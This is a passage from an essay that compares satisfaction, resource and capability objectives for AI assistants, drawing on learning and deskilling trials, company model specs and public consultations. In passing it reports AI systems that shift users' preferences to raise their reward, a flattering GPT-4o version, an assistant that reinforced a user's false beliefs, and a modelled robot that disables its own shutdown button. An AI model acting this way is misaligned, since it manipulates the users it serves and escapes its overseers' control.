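Alkire and Foster have other versions of the index that measure how far people fall below each cutoff, and one gives extra weight to the largest gaps. These versions would reduce the incentive to neglect the worst off, but they require data in which the size of a gap has a clear meaning, such as income. They also still leave out everything that isn't on the list, so if privacy has no weight, a system can sacrifice it for a tiny gain in something that has weight.

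### Audits, minimums and trials

Developers can avoid many of these problems by using capability measures to check a system rather than train it. An auditor can look at each attribute separately, without combining them into a score. Suppose a benefits office replaces its counter with a chatbot and visits fall by half. The auditor could use Anand and colleagues' method and ask former visitors why they stopped coming. Some might prefer the chatbot, while others might be unable to use it. Even a small survey could reveal that blind claimants had lost a way to apply, and the office could then fix that.

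Minimum thresholds also require less precision. Meili, Månsdotter and colleagues (2022), in *An initiative to develop capability-adjusted life years in Sweden (CALY-SWE)*, set out to identify the most important capabilities for people in Sweden and define a sufficient level of each. A developer could adopt similar minimums and refuse to release any version that pushed more people below one of them. No one would have to decide how much friendship is worth a loss of independence. The developer would need about 15,000 people per group to detect a rise from 10 to 11 percent in the share below a minimum.

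People well above a minimum could lose a great deal without falling below it, so their losses would go unnoticed. ICECAP-A similarly misses gains by people already at its top level, whose scores couldn't rise if an assistant helped them do still more. *Capability of well-being* reports an average score of 0.89 for Hungarian adults under 65, and the top level was the most common answer for every attribute except achievement.

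Periodic trials can fill some of these gaps. Health researchers have already used the ICECAP-A questionnaire in a randomised trial of a treatment for knee pain. An AI company could run a similar trial once or twice a year, giving some consenting users a new version and leaving others on the old one. It should keep the results out of training. It should also test what people can do, since a questionnaire alone can't separate ability from confidence. For a tutoring system, pupils could solve unfamiliar problems, first with the tutor and then without it.

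## Whether giving people what they want makes them more or less able

If people become more able by using AI the way they like best, a developer can train for satisfaction and also get much of what capability theorists want. If they become less able, the developer has to choose between satisfaction and capability. Researchers can test which happens by letting some people use AI for a while, taking it away, and comparing what they can do alone with what people who went without it can do.

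### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised it, and then they took an exam without books or AI. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their notes and textbook, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a tutor that used the same model, GPT-4. The tutor had the teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes, and it gave hints instead of answers.

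| How pupils practised | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65 | 32 |

The ordinary chatbot raised pupils' practice scores by 48 percent but lowered their scores by 17 percent on an exam they took alone. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores.

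The lower exam scores more likely came from pupils asking for answers and skipping the thinking than from the chatbot's mistakes. The chatbot gave the right answer only 51 percent of the time when asked for one, but *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, found little sign that these mistakes explained the lower scores. Pupils who had used the tutor believed they had done better on the exam than they had. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't believe they had learned less, so a survey of how much pupils felt they had learned would have missed the harm.

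### Programmers and doctors

Adults can also finish a task with AI and learn less from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports a slightly wider gap, with averages of 50 percent for those who had used the assistant and 67 percent for the others.

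The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The gap in quiz scores was widest for debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. However, the researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, so participants had little reason to learn more than the tasks required.

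These programmers failed to gain a new skill, but people might also lose one they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors looked for this at four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the video. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the study covered 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients might explain some of the drop.

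Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had similar software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
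|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, they did about as well as they had before using it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Some of them performed few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

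Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Regular use may make doctors less watchful when the software is off, and the effect may fade after they stop using it. That would be less serious than a permanent loss of skill, but it would still matter in a hospital that uses the software for only some patients.

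### Trials that found gains

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let some students, chosen at random, use AI and gave them GPT-4o. On a test without AI right afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, a gap that could be due to chance. Some students broke the rules on the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the initial gain, but nobody did on the second.

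As Contractor and Reyes point out, many other experiments test AI in more structured settings than students usually have. In a World Bank programme in Nigeria, for example, teachers guided after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, so the chatbot may not account for everything the students learned. Across 14 experiments by other researchers, AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29.

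*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in a larger trial. In it, 2,383 people took practice tests for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Between two tests, they spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos. The 13 AI tutors included GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. People with an AI tutor improved about as much as those with a human tutor, and about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. The cheapest AI tutor cost 7 cents a session.

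Northcutt and colleagues told the models to teach and excluded participants who made little effort or often switched to other browser tabs. Their trial therefore shows that current models can teach people who want to learn. It is weaker evidence of how people would use the same models if left to themselves.

### Asking for answers or explanations

The age of the model doesn't explain why some trials found harm and others found gains. GPT-4o was used in trials of both kinds. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, found no significant difference between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. GPT-5, a newer model, has also left people less able to work alone.

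Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three short experiments with GPT-5, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the largest, participants worked through fraction problems with or without the model, then did three more alone. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 71 percent of the last three, compared with 77 percent for the others. In a reading experiment, the figures were 76 and 89 percent. People who had used GPT-5 also skipped 8 percent of the final reading questions, compared with 1 percent for the others, which suggests that they gave up more easily. The researchers tested people only minutes after removing the AI, so they don't know how long the effect lasts.

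The harm in the fractions experiment was concentrated among people who asked for answers, who made up 61 percent of the AI group. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who never had AI. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern. Four programmers who had the assistant write everything finished in 19.5 minutes and scored 39 percent on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent.

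People chose how to use the AI in both studies, so more motivated people may simply have asked better questions. Experiments that assign people to different kinds of use avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers steered some learners towards working with the AI instead of having it do the work. This steering raised later test scores in four experiments, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, and showed no clear benefit in the other two.

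What people want from AI also seems to depend on why they are using it. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, only 9 percent of the AI users just had it do the work, and another 27 percent also asked it for explanations. Those students knew their results would affect their pay. Liu and colleagues told participants that their results would not affect their pay, and most asked for answers. A developer who sees only that someone asked for an answer and liked it can't tell whether that person also hoped to learn.

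*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Making help easier to get, as a developer might do to please users, can therefore leave them less able to manage without it.

Pleasing people and teaching them don't always conflict. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues studied 770 high school students in Taipei on a five-month programming course. All of them had a chatbot that held back answers until they had made an effort. Half also had software that chose each practice problem to suit their progress, while the rest worked through a fixed sequence. The students with personalized problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI, apparently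 because they engaged more with the practice, so engagement was a reasonable proxy for learning in this case.

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and the longest covered only one course. Companies have records of millions of people over several years, but as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, it is much easier to see in such records when people use skills than when they acquire them. Practice websites give a partial view of how skills develop. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement, except among people linked to the teams of two elite contests. The best programmers may use AI to practise more, while others use it to avoid practising, but this comparison can't establish whether AI use caused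 the differences in improvement.

### When an assistant changes what people want

Adaptive preferences usually come from poor options, as when Chen from the tutoring example learns to expect little. An assistant could produce them by making one option worse. Someone who always has AI write their code may stay bad at coding, find it unpleasant for that reason, and come to prefer the assistant even more. Like the fox with the grapes, they would dislike coding mainly because it was out of reach.

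Liu and colleagues suggest this could happen because, after a run of instant answers, people may expect every task to take seconds. Working alone then feels harder than it used to, so they ask for help again. The higher rate of skipped questions fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't measure whether anyone's preferences had changed. A person might also try an assistant and realise that they never liked debugging. Researchers could distinguish these cases by teaching people the skill and then asking whether they still preferred to leave it to the AI.

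Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show what such changes do to an AI system's objective. In the usual model, the system takes actions, a fixed function R scores each result, and the system tries to get the largest total. They add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and people in different states of mind score the same action differently. The objective becomes

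total = R_θ(day 1) + R_θ(day 2) + …

and the developer has to say which θ to use on each day.

Suppose Nadia uses an assistant for ten days of maths homework. At first she wants to learn, so she values a day of hints at 2 and a day of answers at −1. After one day of answers, she wants only to finish quickly, so she values a day of answers at 4 and a day of hints at 0. She always values a day without the assistant at 0.

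| Whose values count | Ten days of hints | Ten days of answers | What the assistant gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's at the start | 20 | −10 | Hints |
| Nadia's on each day | 20 | 35 | Answers |
| Nadia's at the end | 20 | 40 | Answers |

If the assistant goes by how Nadia feels each day, it accepts one bad day to gain nine good ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over long periods have roughly this objective. Standard preference training is closer to using Nadia's values at the end, because people judge an answer after it may have influenced them.

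Planning over a shorter period would help in this case. Over two days, hints score 4 and answers score 3, so the assistant would give hints. Answers score higher only over three days or more. But planning over a short period can also make things worse. A misleading headline gets a click today but loses the site its reader's trust later, so a system that plans only for today will choose it.

Going by Nadia's initial values can trap her, although it looks safer. If she first used the assistant during a stressful exam week, when she wanted only answers, it would keep giving her answers after she decided she wanted to learn. It might even try to change her back. Carroll and colleagues also give the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would turn him into a poet and keep him writing, however miserable he became.

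A developer could use a standard other than the values of Nadia's earlier or later self. One option is the values she would have developed without the assistant, but then the assistant gets no credit for improving her values, which is part of a teacher's job. Another is a privileged set of values, such as Harsanyi's informed preferences, but someone has to decide what those are.

Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing only behaviour that every version of the person would find at least as good as having no assistant. Hints pass this test, because they are worth 20 to the Nadia who wants to learn and 0 to the Nadia who wants to finish. Answers fail, because the Nadia who wants to learn values them at −10. But if hints irritated the Nadia who wants to finish, and she valued a day of them at −1, hints would fail too, and the assistant in this example could only do nothing. Carroll and colleagues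 compared eight objectives and found that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

A capability theorist can avoid part of this problem. If Nadia can solve the problems herself and can also get answers quickly, she can act on whichever preference she ends up with. But she needs practice to stay able to solve them, and when she wants to finish, she would rather skip it. Someone who insists on the practice is still favouring her wish to learn over her wish to finish, or relying on a separate judgement that maths is worth knowing.

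### Whether ability with a tool counts

A defender of satisfaction can reply that losing a skill doesn't always make people worse off. Many people gave up long division when they got calculators, and few of them want it back. They knew what they were giving up and had better uses for their time.

Capability theorists should also hesitate to discount what people can do with a tool, since their own theory holds that what a person can do depends partly on their resources. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 36.9 percent of whom described AI as letting them take on work that had been beyond their reach. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI, but it would be odd to dismiss such work because the developers couldn't have done it without AI.

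Taking the tool away is an especially poor test for many disabled people. A wheelchair helps its owner get around even if they can walk no further without it. Similarly, an AI system that reads letters aloud lets a blind person deal with their own post, though a test without the system would show no gain. Patients, too, may care more about whether a doctor finds their polyps than about whether the doctor could have found them without software.

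The comparison with calculators is weaker when people don't know what they are giving up. The Turkish pupils didn't notice that they had learned less. The students in Contractor and Reyes's study judged the effect of AI on their scores fairly accurately, but only if they had used it. Most of the junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that by using AI they were trading depth of learning for speed. One expected never to be as good as programmers who had grown up without it. These developers understand the trade, but some may accept it only because everyone they compete with uses AI.

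Liu and colleagues add that some skills are steps towards others. A pupil who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, and so loses options they haven't yet had a chance to consider. An assistant can also take over most of a pupil's homework, whereas a calculator does only one kind of work. And people need some skill to check what an assistant produces, so the gap in debugging matters. This reason will weaken for routine work as models make fewer mistakes.

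The capability theorist also answers that it matters who controls the tool. A calculator keeps working after its maker goes bankrupt, but someone who rents an assistant can use it only as its provider allows, at the price the provider sets. Suppose Omar, a bookkeeper, earns $4,000 a month with an assistant. Without it he would earn $3,500 if he had kept up his skills and $1,500 if he hadn't. If only one company sold such assistants, it could charge him up to $500 a month in the first case and $2,500 in the second. Until the price rises, Omar may be equally satisfied with the assistant in both cases.

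Competition weakens this argument. If Omar can switch to another company, or run a downloadable model that is a few months behind, no provider can charge him much more than its rivals. He would then depend on AI in general, much as he already does on electricity. But he would still be stuck if a client banned AI for confidential accounts, or if he had to explain the books to a tax inspector in person.

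Capability theorists can accept that people let some skills lapse, depending on how likely people are to lose the tool they rely on, how much they would then be unable to do, and how quickly they could recover. The Norwegian doctors did about as well after giving up their software as they had before they got it, whereas a pupil who never learned fractions would have to start from the beginning. An assistant could therefore reasonably give Nadia hints while she is learning, and give Omar the finished spreadsheet.

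## Who decides what counts as a benefit

Someone has to decide that Nadia should get hints and Omar a finished spreadsheet. Who decides depends on the objective. If it is satisfaction, users decide for themselves. If it is resources, a government or company publicly sets the shares, and users decide what to do with them. If it is capabilities, someone has to choose which abilities matter, and users may disagree with the choice.

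### Whether capability objectives are paternalistic

The charge of paternalism is that a capability objective overrides people's choices for their own good. Suppose a city gives its residents an assistant for dealing with official letters. Rosa, who is 58, wants it to answer hers. The city's list of capabilities includes managing one's own affairs, so the assistant makes her write a first draft every time. Rosa knows what she would lose by handing over the letters, and she would rather spend the time gardening. She can fairly complain that the city is treating her like a child.

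A capability theorist can answer that the city has misused its list. The city could check that Rosa has some way to deal with a letter when the assistant is down, offer her a lesson, and otherwise write her letters. Offering an option, as Sen and Nussbaum recommend, doesn't interfere with her choices.

The answer is less complete when the city's budget is limited. Money it spends on lessons Rosa ignores can't pay for something she wants, so the officials' judgement still partly replaces hers. Public libraries raise the same problem, since they buy books many taxpayers will never read. Few people call libraries oppressive, partly because voters can replace the council that funds them.

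Paternalism is also less of a worry when people ask for restrictions in advance, as Jean does when she has her assistant block gift-card purchases. The same is true when people are too young to decide for themselves. Few people think a seven-year-old should decide whether to learn to read.

Defenders of capabilities can reply that a developer who goes by preferences also makes choices on users' behalf. Suppose a company is deciding whether to offer an assistant that gives answers or one that gives hints. Its users are 80 office workers and 20 students, and each student sends ten times as many messages as each worker. At first, the workers rate answers 9 out of 10 and hints 6, and the students rate answers 8 and hints 5. A month later, after the students have taken an exam, the workers rate answers 8 and hints 5, and the students rate answers 3 and hints 8.

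| How the company counts ratings | Average for answers | Average for hints |
|---|---|---|
| Each user equally, right away | 8.8 | 5.8 |
| Each message equally, right away | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Each user equally, a month later | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Each message equally, a month later | 4.4 | 7.1 |

The company would offer hints under the last method and answers under the others. All four methods rely entirely on users' opinions. Resource theorists face similar choices. For example, a company that defines an equal share as an equal number of tokens has decided that Yoruba speakers will get less content than English speakers.

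The counter-charge shows that no objective is neutral, but it doesn't show that all objectives are equally paternalistic. A company can choose a survey date without believing that it knows better than Rosa how she should live. It can also choose the date that makes its most profitable product look best. That wouldn't be paternalism, because the company wouldn't be acting for her good, but it could easily be worse for her. Rosa can read a published list of capabilities and dispute it, whereas she may never learn how the company weighted her ratings.

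### What OpenAI says it is aiming for

In August 2025, a few months after withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. This standard is close to preference satisfaction, judged at the end of a task.

The company also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people also return out of habit or loneliness, so return visits are still a form of engagement. OpenAI argues that its goals match its users', since people who get real help will want to keep subscribing. This is often true, but if a student learned enough to stop needing ChatGPT, OpenAI would lose a subscriber even though a capability theorist would call the outcome a success.

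One of OpenAI's examples fits capabilities better than satisfaction. If someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer. This leaves the decision to the user, as OpenAI says, but it also denies them the opinion they asked for.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" is reasonable, since a long session can be worth having, but it means someone at OpenAI has to decide which sessions are beneficial. Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that session length alone isn't enough to decide this.

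OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It argues that training them to decide which instructions to obey, based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, would make the company a judge of morality on a very broad scale. Its models are instead meant to follow a chain of command, which amounts to satisfying preferences within limits that OpenAI sets. A few hard rules apply to everyone, and developers and users can change the other settings, which OpenAI calls defaults. For example, a user can ask ChatGPT for insulting jokes about themselves, but not for help building a bomb. If someone wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first asking them to justify the business.

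In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. Another is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This closely resembles practical reason, one of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. OpenAI also added defaults about supporting agency. Users can override defaults, so Rosa could presumably tell the assistant to skip the lesson and write the letter.

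Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide on reflection as a decision they have already made.

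In effect, OpenAI lets something like Harsanyi's informed preferences guide what a model brings up, but not what it does. This is sensible when the user is there to reply. An agent working overnight for someone can't always ask, so it sometimes has to act on a guess or stop. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

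OpenAI uses the Model Spec to train and test its models, but the models don't fully follow it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Reuters story, adds that the company is exploring new training methods to close the gap. In March, OpenAI had explained that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, can't cover every situation, and can produce a model that gives the right answers for unintended reasons. It also published tests based on the Model Spec. These check how a model replies, so a model could pass them all without making its users any more able to act for themselves.

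### What Anthropic and Microsoft say

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it makes their lives better. It also wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives.

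Anthropic also addresses the problem of Nadia and Omar. It accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve should get help learning. Because the person's own considered view decides, this standard is closer to Harsanyi's informed preferences than to a list of capabilities. Anthropic also makes a capability argument, that people who can build more of what they imagine are often better able to direct their own lives.

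Anthropic says it uses the constitution at several stages of training, including when it has Claude write practice conversations and rank possible answers. The constitution therefore affects how Claude behaves, but it doesn't give wellbeing a numerical weight, so readers can't work out how much user approval Anthropic would give up for greater wellbeing.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft opened for public consultation in September 2026, is mainly about keeping people in charge. It aims to ensure that people keep meaningful control over superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The draft also ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy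 and task completion, according to the trade magazine THE Journal.

Human control protects satisfaction, resources and capabilities, but it is distinct from all three. Requiring it would rule out the robot in Heitzig and Potham's model, which disables its own destroy button. But an app that keeps Jean up until three in the morning could obey every shutdown command and still be bad for her. It also matters who has control, because the monitor in Jean's house would do exactly what Karl told it to.

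Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the company's draft code of conduct a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

None of the three companies makes a fair distribution of resources the objective of its models. OpenAI comes closest. It says that AI should be freely available and that its benefits should not be concentrated in a few hands, but this is a goal for the company rather than for its models.

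### What 80,508 users said

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to a version of Claude that conducts interviews. Anthropic collected 80,508 interviews in 70 languages from people in 159 countries. The interviewer asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and later how AI could develop in ways that went against what they valued. Claude then assigned each person one main hope and any number of worries. The table lists the five most common of each.

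| Main hope | Share | Worry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better work | 18.8% | Unreliable AI | 26.7% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Managing daily life | 13.5% | Loss of autonomy and agency | 21.9% |
| More free time | 11.1% | Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Poor governance | 14.7% |

People's hopes for AI don't all fit one measure. Anthropic estimates that about a third of people wanted more time, money or mental space, which are mostly resources. About a fifth wanted to learn, heal or grow, which is closer to expanding their capabilities.

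People also disagreed about how much an assistant should defer to its users. Of those interviewed, 11.7 percent worried that AI is too restricted or paternalistic, and 10.8 percent worried that it is too agreeable. A company that made its assistant more compliant for the first group could easily make things worse for the second. Letting each person choose how critical the assistant should be would help some of them. But it might not have helped one American, who said that Claude had reinforced their inaccurate view of family problems and should have been more critical, because people in that position may see the need for criticism only afterwards.

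The answers also depended on how long the interviewer kept asking. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they talked about their lives outside work. An office worker in Colombia said AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A company that looked only at this person's requests would see someone who wanted help with work. This supports Harsanyi's preference for considered wishes over immediate ones, but it also means whoever writes the follow-up questions influences the result.

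Many people had hopes and fears about the same thing. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Thirty-three percent of people mentioned learning as a benefit, and 17 percent worried about losing the ability to think for themselves. Of those who mentioned learning, 91 percent had already experienced the benefit, while 46 percent of those worried about losing skills had seen it happen. Teachers were at least two and a half times as likely as the average person to have seen this loss, presumably in their pupils. The Turkish pupils didn't notice that they had learned less, so it makes sense to ask teachers as well as learners.

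Priorities varied by region. Learning was the main hope of 14 percent of people in Central Asia and 13 percent in South Asia, compared with 8 percent worldwide. Starting a business was a more common hope in Africa and Latin America, while help with managing life was especially popular in North America. About 23,000 of the interviews came from North America and only about 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa, which has far more people. If a developer used the worldwide totals to decide which capabilities matter, North Americans as a group would have more than eleven times as much influence as sub-Saharan Africans.

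The interviews left out people who don't use Claude. They also began by asking about hopes, which Anthropic acknowledges may have made the answers more positive. Some people may have been reluctant to criticise AI to an AI made by the company running the interviews. The percentages therefore can't show what people in general want. The participants told Anthropic about their hopes and fears, but they had no power over what it did next.

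### Experts, the public, users and lawmakers

Companies can ask experts to decide what a good answer looks like. OpenAI says it worked with more than 90 physicians from over 30 countries to write scoring guides for complex conversations. It later consulted more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this work led to 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards in sensitive conversations.

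Experts are qualified to judge which remarks suggest that someone is losing touch with reality, but less qualified to decide how much independence a healthy adult should want. A psychiatrist can tell Rosa whether her dislike of paperwork is a symptom of depression. If it isn't, Rosa can judge at least as well as the psychiatrist whether gardening is a better use of her time.

Sen would give the choice of capabilities to public discussion. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried something similar with about 1,000 Americans. The experiment had four stages:

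1. Participants proposed rules for an AI system's behaviour and voted on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
2. Software divided participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers kept statements that had broad support in both groups, removed duplicates and reworded the rest so that they could be used in training.
3. They trained one model on the public's rules and another on rules that Anthropic had written.
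4. They compared the two models on standard tests.

The two sets of rules overlapped by about half. The public's rules put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on them was less biased than the other model in all nine social categories of a standard test, including age, disability and race, and about as good at language and maths. In March 2024, Anthropic added a principle from this experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

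That is a real change for people like Ben, whom the tutoring tool in the earlier example served badly. But it was a single principle, and Anthropic chose whether to adopt it. The participants were all American, although people use Claude worldwide. The voting rule also favours ideas that most people already accept. If 20 of 1,000 participants were blind, a proposal about screen readers would pass only if hundreds of sighted people supported it. The participants did support accessibility in this case, but a minority with a less popular request would have had no protection.

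OpenAI's usual process gives the public less influence. Anyone who works there can propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes, but its employees decide which suggestions to accept. Microsoft's consultation could have the same limit unless the company commits in advance to acting on what people tell it.

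If users can choose their own modes, they don't have to agree on what counts as a benefit. OpenAI says ChatGPT's users can choose its basic style and tone and adjust how warm it is. Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in wellbeing mode, which would let people choose something more important than tone. Rosa could have her letters written while her neighbour took the lessons. But the company still decides which options to offer and sets the default, which many people will never change. Individual choice also can't settle conflicts between people, such as Jean and Karl's dispute over the monitor, or determine how to share 12 hours of tutoring among three pupils.

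Laws can settle such conflicts, and they bind even unwilling companies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. Lawmakers also have a claim to authority that companies lack, because voters can remove them. But lawmakers work slowly and usually write one rule for many different people, as New York did when it suspended AI tutoring for all its younger pupils. Laws are therefore better for setting minimums than for deciding what each person should aim for.

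A city could combine all four methods. The law could require the city's letter-writing assistant to work with screen readers and to offer every resident a way to reach a human official. A panel of residents that included disabled people and people who don't use AI could choose which other abilities the city should support, and experts could test whether the assistant supported those abilities. Rosa would then decide whether she wanted the lessons. The city would have good reason to overrule her only if her choice harmed someone else, or if she hadn't understood what she was giving up.
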